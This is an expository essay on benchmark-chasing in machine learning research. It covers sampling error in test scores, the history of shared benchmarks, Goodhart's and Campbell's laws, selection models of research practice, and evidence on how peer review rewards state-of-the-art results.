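# Benchmark-chasing in machine learning research as competition on a proxy

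## What is a benchmark score supposed to measure?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with fixed test data and a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might use ten thousand images of handwritten digits and score a program by the percentage it names correctly. Public leaderboards rank the scores, and the best score so far is called the "state of the art", or SOTA. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it outperforms the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

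Benchmark-chasing is the pursuit of the best score on a benchmark as an end in itself. The goal of the research is a method that works on new data and in practical use. Labelling the digits in one particular test set isn't useful in itself, since people did that long ago. No one can measure progress toward the goal directly, so researchers use the score as a proxy, or measurable substitute. Critics have long feared that competition on the proxy rewards whatever raises the score, including habits that do nothing for the goal. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what a score can measure when nobody is chasing it.

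### Training data, test data and sampling error

A program that learns from examples can do very well on those same examples by memorising them, so researchers divide their data. They use a training set to build the trained program, or model, and score it on a test set, or holdout, which they kept out of training. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe this as trial and error in which researchers may train the model however they like, as long as it then does well on the test.

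Researchers want to know a model's accuracy on a whole population of cases, which is the chance that the model is right about a new case drawn from that population. They estimate it with accuracy on the test set, which is the share of examples the model gets right in a sample from the population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same idea to language models, treating the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions and the score as an estimate of the underlying skill.

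Write p for the population accuracy and n for the number of test examples. Each example then resembles the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between test accuracy and population accuracy, is the square root of that:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

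At 95% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.0475/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. On 500 examples it is about 1 point. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Test accuracy falls within two standard errors of population accuracy about 95% of the time, so a score of 95% on 500 examples is compatible with a true figure from roughly 93% to 97%. Some well-known tests are smaller. HumanEval, a test of programming skill, has 164 questions, and a model that gets 85% right has a standard error of 2.8 points.

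The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws, but often they are not. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems that each appear in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this grouping in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled.

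The formula also assumes that nobody used the test set to build or choose the model, so textbooks tell researchers not to use the test data until the end of the work. Few follow this advice. Hardt and Recht note that researchers often evaluate models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, using each result to inform the next design. How much this inflates scores is partly a theoretical question and partly an empirical one.

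### How shared benchmarks arose

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and had 50 people write out the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters on punch cards. Several laboratories already had methods for reading handwriting, but *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that only the inventors had tested them. One method with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on their characters. Woody Bledsoe, one of its inventors, asked for the cards, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, which was probably the first training/test split. He got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and got 41.7% wrong.

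The test set contains 360 characters from ten writers, so Chow's figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, or more if one accounts for similarities among characters by the same writer. Highleyman himself called his data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

Few people used the set, and the practice had largely lapsed before new funding revived it. US agencies had lost faith in artificial intelligence during the 1970s, after a series of projects delivered far less than they promised. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, won back funding for speech recognition with the common task framework. Every team worked on the same closely defined task with the same data, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the results. Funders could now follow progress without relying on the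 researchers' own accounts. Researchers complained that it was like being in first grade again, but some who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

The habit spread through machine learning with the UCI repository, a collection of datasets that David Aha, then a doctoral student, put online in 1987. Complaints about benchmark-chasing are almost as old. Aha recalls a workshop at a 1995 conference where Lorenza Saitta denounced the repository for encouraging dull papers that each reported a small gain from a slight variation on a known algorithm.

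Prizes and bigger datasets made benchmark scores matter more. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film-rating predictions by 10%. It released 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers, set three million aside for scoring and ran a public leaderboard. About 40,000 teams formed to compete. ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by about 49,000 online workers, was the basis for a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. Its best-known task was to sort images into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple computing units, won that task by a wide margin, which led much of the field to turn to deep learning. Benchmark scores now have an audience well beyond researchers. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that technology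 executives recite to shareholders their companies' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audits of British universities: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

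The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases came from Texarkana, where contractors who taught struggling pupils were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test, and were found to be teaching the answers to its items. Campbell thought such tests were good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. He added that people still disagreed about whether it would have been acceptable to drill pupils on similar items from other tests. Machine learning researchers now have the same disagreement about benchmarks.

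Campbell's law covers damage to the activity as well as to the measure, and the two need not occur together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates them formally, using G for the goal and M for the proxy. In the weak form of the law, M and G stop being correlated as someone pushes M upwards, so a higher M is no longer evidence of a higher G. In the strong form, pushing M upwards drives G down to its minimum. In the benign form, the correlation disappears but G still rises to its maximum.

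MNIST, a 1998 set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, looks like a benign case of benchmark-chasing. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes on the test set, and differences among models at that level carry almost no information. But those models do read digits better than the best entry on the 1999 leaderboard, which made 70 mistakes.

How a proxy and a goal come apart is a further matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both take up a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, with four mechanisms:

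- Regressional: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so whoever selects on the proxy alone gets less of the goal than the proxy suggests. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values.
- Causal: the two go together without the proxy producing the goal, so raising the proxy directly leaves the goal where it was. Memorising the answers to a test would be a case.
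- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy on purpose.

Only the last of these requires bad faith. Even when every researcher in a contest is scrupulous, the winner is partly lucky, and in evolutionary models of science, habits that raise scores can spread among people who believe in them.

### What a higher score may fail to bring

Suppose a new method raises accuracy on a benchmark from 94% to 95%. The gain may vanish on new examples from the same source, since it can come from luck or from adaptive overfitting, the inflation in scores that arises when researchers choose models based on earlier results on the same test set. Models trained on large parts of the internet may also have seen test examples in their training data, which is called contamination. Researchers can check a gain directly by collecting new examples with the original procedure and scoring the models again, as they have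 done for several image benchmarks. For school mathematics, they can generate the new examples from templates instead. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) uses templates that keep the reasoning of a word problem fixed and vary details such as names and numbers, so that one problem yields millions of versions. Earlier work of this kind in English found that changing only the names and numbers lowered models' scores significantly.

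A gain that holds on fresh examples may not carry over to different data for the same kind of task. MNIST, for example, does not test for this. In the original government data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting the data again. That made the test set a proper sample of the training population, as the sampling formula requires, but the test could no longer measure whether a program trained on the employees' handwriting can read the students'. Such a difference between the test data and the data a model meets later is called distribution shift, and it can have large effects even when the task stays the same. Enevoldsen and colleagues posed matched problems in 15 languages and estimated that a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does about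 as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

A method can do well on all the data anyone has thought to collect and still have no practical use. The team that reached Netflix's 10% improvement target in June 2009 had combined 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the million-dollar prize but never used the system, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the effort of running it. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007 and could now see what customers watched, paused and abandoned, which mattered more to it than how many stars they would give a film. The improvement on the hidden ratings was real, and testing on a fresh sample of ratings from before 2006 could not have exposed the problem. Orr and Kang treat the case as one of construct validity, which is whether a test captures what it stands for.

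### Scores and rankings

A benchmark gives each model a score and ranks the models against each other. A bank that wants to read cheques automatically needs the score, because it has to know how many cheques the program will misread. A researcher choosing between two methods needs only the ranking.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate, and accurate scores don't always establish a ranking. If three models score 90%, 93% and 95% on a benchmark and then 80%, 84% and 87% on new data, every benchmark score was at least eight points too high, but the ranking was right. If two models score 95.0% and 95.1% on 10,000 examples, both scores are probably accurate to within half a point, but the difference is too small to show which model is better.

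An unusually easy draw of test examples usually raises every model's score, so part of the sampling error cancels when two models' scores are compared. For two models with standard errors a and b and a correlation r between their results on individual questions, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as √(a² + b² − 2rab). Two models at 95% on 10,000 examples have standard errors of 0.22 points each. The standard error of the difference is 0.31 points if their results are uncorrelated and 0.22 if the correlation is 0.5. In either case, a lead of 0.1 points could easily be due to sampling error.

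Hardt defends benchmarks on the basis of this distinction in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that in image classification, the ranking of models has largely carried over from one dataset to another while their accuracies have not, so rankings are the main scientific contribution of benchmarks. He is less confident about language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more on the kind of question in the test.

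Many current leaderboards also combine results from many tasks, and a combined ranking can depend on which other models are in it. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with ranks that add up to 4, against 5 for B. Then two weaker models join. Both rank below A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's ranks now add up to 6 and B's still add up to 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

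## How does competition on a proxy change which practices survive?

If a high ranking helps researchers publish and find jobs, it also affects what the next generation learns, because successful researchers train more students. Competition can then change the habits of a whole field even if no individual researcher changes how they work. Two models describe this process in detail, one for science in general and one for competitive institutions in general. Neither was built for machine learning, so anyone who applies them to benchmarks has to check their assumptions first.

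### Selection among laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, asked why researchers in psychology and biomedicine keep using methods that statisticians have criticised for decades. One common criticism is that studies have too little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect. In 1962, the psychologist Jacob Cohen urged his colleagues to raise it. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of published research from 1960 to 2011 and found that the average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no upward trend.

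They explained this by selection. Darwin's argument requires only that traits vary, that the variation affects reproduction, and that traits are inherited. Laboratories vary in their methods, some methods yield more publications and therefore more jobs, and students adopt their supervisors' methods. The methods that yield more publications can then spread even if nobody cheats or responds to incentives.

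The model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, a tenth of which are true. Each laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and an effort e between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes. Its chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false is

α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

and its chance of starting a study in any time step is

h = 1 − 0.2·log₁₀ e

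More effort means fewer errors and fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W at 0.8, the formulas give these figures for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per step | Publications per step | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 69% |
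| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as one with an effort of 75, the starting value in the simulations. It also makes slightly more true discoveries per step (0.08 against 0.05), because it runs more studies. But it harms readers, who can't tell those discoveries from the much larger number of false ones.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes after each step. Of another random ten, the one with the most accumulated rewards founds a new laboratory, which inherits its level of effort with an occasional small change. Over a million steps, effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose. When they held effort constant and let power evolve instead, the laboratories' methods came to give a positive result for every hypothesis.

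Repeating published studies slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath's model favoured replication. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and then earned the highest rewards. Because the most rewarded laboratories produced the new ones, those few were enough to spread careless methods.

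*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the original program had ignored each laboratory's own tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, replication spread until, after about 730,000 steps, nearly every study was a replication. By then effort had fallen so far that testing new hypotheses brought greater rewards, and replication declined again. Effort still ended as low as in the original simulation. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a published correction and kept their conclusions.

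The result depends on how publication works. Smaldino and McElreath expect it to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort speeds up output. If journals published everything, then by the formulas above, the least careful laboratory's advantage over the careful one would shrink from almost nine times to 1.6 times, and what remained would be entirely due to speed. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked how common or prestigious negative results would have to become to slow the decline. They point to registered reports, for which a journal reviews the research plan and commits to publishing the paper before anyone knows the result. These papers report negative results much more often than the rest of the literature.

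A harder problem for the 2016 model is that it doesn't match its own evidence. Statistical power stayed low for five decades but didn't fall, whereas the simulated laboratories get worse until they reach the limit. Nothing in the simulation stops this decline, because a laboratory's wish to find the truth doesn't affect what it does.

### Practices as directions

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, added such a wish to a model of any institution that ranks people by a proxy, including schools that rank by test scores and markets that rank by profit. In the model, ways of working, which Braganza calls practices, spread as people learn them from one another.

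The model represents a practice as an arrow. One axis stands for the proxy and another for the goal, and the angle between them is the goal angle, γ. The arrow's length is the effort e that a person puts in, and its angle from the proxy axis is the practice angle, θ. Projecting the arrow onto each axis gives what the work is worth:

proxy value = e·cos θ

goal value = e·cos(γ − θ)

When γ = 45° and effort is 1, a pure proxy practice (θ = 0°) scores 1 on the proxy and 0.71 on the goal, while a pure goal practice (θ = 45°) scores 0.71 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. Ranking people on the proxy therefore favours the first practice, although the second does more good. Someone using the goal practice could tie by raising their effort to 1.41. But the model sets the cost of effort e at e²/t, where t is the person's talent, so their cost would be twice that of an equally talented rival.

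At γ = 0° there is no conflict, since whatever raises the proxy serves the goal equally. At 90° a pure proxy practice does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. γ describes the practices available to people, which may differ from the ones they use now. Suppose γ is 90° and everyone works at θ = 45°. Whoever works harder then scores higher on both axes, and the correlation between proxy and goal is perfect. That correlation breaks down once someone discovers a practice closer to the proxy axis and others copy it. A strong past correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness is therefore weak evidence about γ.

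### How much competition is best?

Braganza's simulations have 100 people, or agents, and each round has two phases. In the first, the agents adjust their effort. They want to be above a survival threshold, the proxy value that separates the losing share c of the population from the rest. At c = 0.9, only the top tenth are safe. Agents' satisfaction with their position follows prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. The effect of a surplus or shortfall grows less than proportionally with its size, and a shortfall counts 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus. Agents also gain g times their goal value, where g is the strength of their intrinsic motive to serve the goal, and effort reduces their satisfaction.

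In the second phase, each agent below the threshold has a 10% chance of being replaced by a successor to a randomly chosen winner. The successor inherits the winner's practice angle, with a random change of about 2°, but its talent is drawn independently. So competition selects for both talented agents and proxy-oriented practices, but only the practices accumulate over generations. In the simulations, some talented agents fell below the threshold even though they contributed more to the goal than many who passed it.

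With γ = 45°, no intrinsic motive and 100 rounds, performance on the goal peaked at a competition level of about 0.6. Agents have little reason to work when competition is weak, and many give up when it is very strong because they are too far below the threshold. Practices also drift towards the proxy, and stronger competition speeds up the drift.

The figure of 0.6 is weak evidence of how competitive research ought to be. Most of it is due to discouragement, since the best level of competition moved only to about 0.7 when Braganza switched selection off. The peak disappeared when he made satisfaction proportional to the distance from the threshold and chose successors in proportion to their proxy values. A more general lesson is that an institution that sets the level of competition by watching the proxy would set it too high. In the runs with γ at 90°, the proxy still peaked near 0.6, but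 the goal did best under much weaker competition.

### Lock-in

Without an intrinsic motive, selection keeps pushing practices towards θ = 0°. When Braganza set g to 1 and ran the model for 10,000 rounds, the drift stopped before reaching 0°. The level of competition affected how quickly practices reached their final angle, but hardly changed that angle. The best level of competition fell to about 0.2, because stronger competition no longer brought any benefit, only discouragement.

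It may seem odd that a private motive can restrain selection that sees only the proxy. A simplified calculation shows how it happens. Replace the threshold with a fixed reward of one unit for each unit of proxy value, and keep γ at 45°, g at 1 and talent at 10. An agent who weighs both rewards against the cost will choose an effort of

e = 5·(cos θ + cos(45° − θ))

An agent with a pure proxy practice then puts in an effort of 8.5 and reaches a proxy value of 8.5. An agent at θ = 11° finds the work more worthwhile, so it puts in 9.1 and wins with a proxy value of 8.9. An agent with a pure goal practice reaches only 6.0. Selection in this version favours agents who care about the goal, up to the point where their extra effort no longer makes up for their less efficient practice. If g is zero, caring about the goal brings no extra effort, and the pure proxy practice wins.

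Braganza calls the resulting state lock-in. The agents value the goal and know they are serving it poorly, but the system does not change, because any agent who moves towards the goal while the others do not falls behind on the proxy. He sees the same pattern in standardised tests and the journal impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), which persist despite widespread dissatisfaction.

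People may also have more control over their methods than the basic model allows. In another set of runs, agents could change their practice angle as well as their effort. The population settled almost at once at roughly twice the angle it had reached when practices were inherited. Letting people choose their practices helps the goal, provided that they care about the goal.

Braganza argues that a partial decline fits the evidence on study sizes better than a collapse does. Statistical power that stays low and flat is consistent with lock-in after the drift had finished, but also with selection never having affected power, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

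### Rewarding one task out of several

The idea of agents with two motives comes from economics. Steven Kerr's influential 1975 article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, described organisations that reward one thing and want another. Economists later developed multitasking models, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer's measure of performance captures them imperfectly. Their standard conclusion is that the worse the measure, the weaker the incentives should be.

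A minimal model can use Braganza's angle, γ. Suppose an employer pays a rate β for each unit of proxy value, and effort e costs the worker e²/2. A worker who cares only about pay directs all effort at the proxy and chooses e = β. This produces a goal value of β·cos γ at a cost of β²/2. Goal value minus cost is largest when β = cos γ. At γ = 45° the best rate is 0.71, and at 90° it is zero, which means a fixed wage. Fixed wages are common, which economists have taken as a sign that good measures of performance are rare.

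Applied to research, the argument implies that hiring committees and reviewers should give a benchmark less weight the more easily people can raise their scores on it without serving the goal. Braganza adds that economists tend to assume the market limits how bad a company's incentives can get, because a company that rewards the wrong thing loses money and may go out of business. Research may lack this safeguard, since no comparable process eliminates a whole academic field. Machine learning is a mixed case because companies use its methods and can reject them, as Netflix did with the winning entry to its own contest.

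### Creative and mechanical effort

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, model machine learning contests such as those on Kaggle, a website where companies and researchers set prediction tasks and award prizes for the best scores. Contestants divide their time between creative and mechanical effort. Creative effort, such as designing a new algorithm, raises the score and also serves the host, who wants ideas that will work on later problems. Mechanical effort, such as trying out standard packages and searching through hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), raises only the score. In the ImageNet contest, Qiu and colleagues count the deep network that won in 2012 as creative and the tuning of known methods as mechanical.

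A contestant's expected score is the sum of what creative and mechanical effort yield. Creative effort yields more for abler contestants, while mechanical effort yields the same for everyone. Contestants benefit from their prize and from the reputation their score builds, but incur a penalty that depends on their total effort. Qiu and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium, in which no contestant can do better by being the only one to change strategy. All contestants follow the same strategy in this equilibrium, and abler ones have average scores at least as high as those of less able ones.

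Some tuning is part of any competent work, so Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking as doing more mechanical and less creative work in a contest than the same person would do alone with no prize at stake. In their model, everyone below a certain level of ability hacks and nobody above it does. When the prizes favour the top ranks more strongly, contestants of low ability hack more, but those of high ability do more creative work and the winning entry becomes more original.

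The apparent conflict with Braganza's finding that strong competition is harmful arises because the two models measure different outcomes. Braganza measures the average contribution of a population over many generations, as habits spread from winners to newcomers. Qiu and colleagues model a single contest in which the host cares about the best entry and entrants don't learn from one another. If a field takes one winning method from each contest and ignores the rest, steep prizes look beneficial. If it also adopts the winners' working habits, the drift Braganza describes can occur as well.

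The evidence from Kaggle fits the model but tests it only loosely. Qiu and colleagues studied 26 contests and treated a steady rise in a contestant's scores over successive submissions as a sign of creative effort, though patient tuning could produce the same rise. They found this pattern more often among more able contestants and in contests with three prizes or fewer, which they took to mean that the rewards were concentrated at the top. In a later version of the paper, they used a language model to classify the techniques in 1,355 contest entries with public code. The average entry used 13.2 mechanical techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Each additional creative technique was associated with a score about 0.86 percentage points higher, compared with 0.05 points for each mechanical one. The labels are uncertain, since a stronger language model gave the same label to only 63% of the techniques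 classified as creative. If the labels are roughly right, mechanical techniques were common but each added very little to the score.

The model also assumes that mechanical work is worthless to the host. One winning entry in a contest to predict heart disease averaged the predictions of copies trained from 20 random starting points. Qiu and colleagues class this as mechanical, but averaging normally makes predictions steadier for new patients as well as for those in the test set. The winner also passed over the version with the highest validation score, which had begun to exploit quirks in how the data were split, and Qiu and colleagues class that decision as creative. Their distinction is partly between careful and careless work, and careful work can be routine.

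The later version adds the effect of AI tools. If these make mechanical effort productive enough, contestants of every ability rely on it entirely, and a high score is no longer evidence of ability. If the tools raise productivity by less, the most able contestants still stand out.

### Which assumptions fit machine learning?

Machine learning research seems to meet some of the conditions for selection. Researchers differ in how much they tune, how many variants they try and which results they report, and students learn these habits from supervisors and published code. It is less certain that high scores decide whose work passes peer review and gets used.

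Researchers also compete differently in papers than in contests, according to *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report by the organisers of three contests. Research papers have to be novel, so the most skilled people spend their time tuning methods they invented themselves. Contestants use whichever methods they think will win, whoever invented them. The organisers scored entries on a completely new test set, and the results drew attention to effective techniques that researchers had neglected. Tuning one's own method harder than its rivals could therefore spread through publication but give no advantage in an open contest, where other contestants tune the rival methods too.

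Readers of the journals in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation see only that a laboratory's result was positive. Machine learning groups that compete on a benchmark all face the same test, and a large false improvement is hard to produce by accident. Two equally good models with an accuracy of 95% on 10,000 examples will often score at least 0.1 percentage points apart, but a gap of a full point would almost never arise by chance. False discoveries should therefore be common among small gains and rare among large ones, at least for researchers who make only one attempt.

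Repeating a study is also easier in machine learning than in psychology, where by one estimate researchers replicate less than 1% of the work. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can rerun a published method. Rerunning it on the same test set can reveal a mistake or a lucky run, but somebody has to collect new data to find out whether the method works well only on that test set.

Many researchers surely have an intrinsic motive to make their methods work outside the benchmark. Braganza points out that the strength of this motive depends on how much people care about the goal and on whether they know how their actions affect it. A researcher sees a change's effect on the test score within hours or days, but may never learn its effect on new data.

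The most important assumption is that there are easy ways to raise the score that do nothing for the goal, and that researchers copy them. All these models include such an option, but none is evidence that it exists on any actual benchmark. If improving the method is the easiest way to raise the score, competition will spread better methods, however ambitious the competitors are. The habit of trying fifty random starting points and reporting the best can spread through a whole field, whereas a single lucky starting point helps one paper and can't be passed on to students. For developers of language models, the easy options include training for the kind of question in the test, so they are in a different kind of competition.

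The size of γ therefore has to be measured, and it may differ between benchmarks. One way to estimate it is to take the methods that won on an old test set and score them on fresh examples. Gains from practices near the proxy axis would shrink or vanish on the fresh examples.

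## Does the top score decide what is published and adopted?

Competition for benchmark scores can change a field's habits only if high scores help researchers get ahead. Machine learning researchers usually build their careers by publishing at a few large conferences. Reviewers select the papers, employers look at whose papers were accepted, and other researchers may then cite the work, reuse its code or adopt its method.

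Many researchers believe that the top score matters at every stage of this process. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes paper acceptance as heavily influenced by progress on state-of-the-art (SOTA) metrics. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) call acceptance at the leading conferences "a valuable commodity" in the evaluation of researchers. Both statements are testimony from people who know the field, but measurements of peer review give a less clear picture.

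### What reviewers reward

Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six major conferences for "state of the art" and its variants.

| Conference | Accepted papers, 2025 | Share with the phrase, 2021 | Share with the phrase, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 3,342 | 22% | 23% |
| ICLR | 3,704 | 29% | 24% |
| NeurIPS | 5,812 | 25% | 28% |
| AAAI | 3,182 | 37% | 36% |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 2,871 | 53% | 41% |
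| ACL (language) | 1,699 | 33% | 20% |

Across all six, the share fell from 33% to 29%. So most accepted papers don't use the phrase, although some of them claim the best result in other words. Oh looked only at accepted papers, so the count can't show whether the claim helps a paper get accepted. If 29% of rejected papers also used the phrase, it would make no difference to acceptance.

ICLR also makes the papers it rejects public. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, used 427 submissions from 2017 to train and test simple programs that predicted acceptance from features such as the number of equations. The best program was right 65.3% of the time, against 57.6% for always guessing rejection. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points when it wasn't told whether the abstract contained "state of the art", and by 5.4 points when it wasn't told whether the paper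 had an appendix. Such drops show that a feature helps the prediction, but not whether it counts for or against a paper. The 3.5-point drop is also too small to mean much, because the test set contained only about a twentieth of the papers and a single paper changed accuracy by almost five points.

Kang and colleagues also had 275 reviews of 137 papers from ACL 2017, in which reviewers scored several qualities separately. Their overall recommendations correlated most strongly with substance, meaning the amount of work (0.59), and clarity (0.42). The correlation was only 0.15 for meaningful comparison (how well a paper compares its results with the best earlier methods) and 0.01 for soundness. Authors and reviewers had volunteered this material, and ACL accepted 64% of the papers, so these papers were probably better than the average submission. Reviewers did not separately score whether a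 paper beat the state of the art, but such a result may have affected how substantial the paper seemed to them.

Originality hardly mattered in that sample (0.08). But *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021) found that originality, clarity and substance were the main qualities that led ICLR reviewers to recommend a paper. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied over 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that acceptance was more likely when authors wrote clearly and gave prompt, substantial answers to reviewers' objections. These are correlations, and authors with strong results may find objections easier to answer.

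Chance plays a large part too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, and each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate, roughly 26%, would have raised that share to 74%. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained models to predict decisions from images of a paper's pages, including its results tables. On a set of ICLR papers, half of them accepted, the best model was right 68% of the time, but accuracy was close to chance for papers with middling ratings. The paper estimates, very roughly, that noise in the decisions would limit even an ideal predictor to about 80%.

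The authors' employer also seems to matter. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found strong institutional bias in decisions, even after controlling for paper quality.

Any preference for record scores is probably weak because so many other things influence publication and adoption, but a weak preference can still have an effect if it is consistent. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of papers with a record score and 25% of equally good papers without one. An individual author would hardly notice the difference. But if laboratories produced new laboratories in proportion to the number of papers they published, a habit that always produced records would spread from 10% of laboratories to 41% in ten academic generations. That would take decades, unless researchers also copied the habit from one another.

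Direct complaints about reviewers are mostly anecdotes. A tweet from 2019 quoted a three-line review whose main objection was that the results did not beat the state of the art. Oh reports that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the latest SOTA, but does not count how often, and a reviewer who asks for a comparison is not necessarily demanding a win. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) advises reviewers to ask themselves whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, they should prefer a paper that presents a single simple idea along with two negative results over one that combines three ideas for the same improvement in performance without testing which of them helped. This advice suggests that reviewers do not always prefer the simpler paper.

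### What influential papers value

Birhane and colleagues read the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 to find out what the field prizes. They marked each sentence in the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion that presented some quality as desirable. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation to other data or tasks in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained how the project served a need in society. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, but agreed well on which values were the most common.

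These figures describe how researchers present their work in successful papers. They can't show that performance brings citations, because Birhane and colleagues did not read rarely cited papers for comparison, and almost anyone who proposes a new algorithm will mention how well it works. The emphasis on performance also may not be unique to machine learning. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists performance among ten popular values found in 100 abstracts from several branches of computer science.

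A high score doesn't guarantee attention either. *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* (2018) found that papers experts had listed as the state of the art in deep learning rarely appeared among the top results of two academic search engines. This is weak evidence about citations, since a search engine that ranks by citations favours papers that have had time to collect them.

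### Concentration on a few datasets

Researchers who want a recognised score have to test on data that other people use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far this concentrates research, using a public catalogue called Papers With Code. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If papers on a task use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and x̄ is the average over all n datasets, the coefficient is

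G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. It is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. For example, five datasets used 58, 20, 11, 6 and 5 times give a coefficient of 0.60, which was the median for a task in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language processing. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use in the catalogue.

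Many of the popular datasets were also borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their methods on data developed for image generation. A score on borrowed data may be a worse proxy for what the researchers want, although a dataset can suit a second task well, especially if somebody adds new labels.

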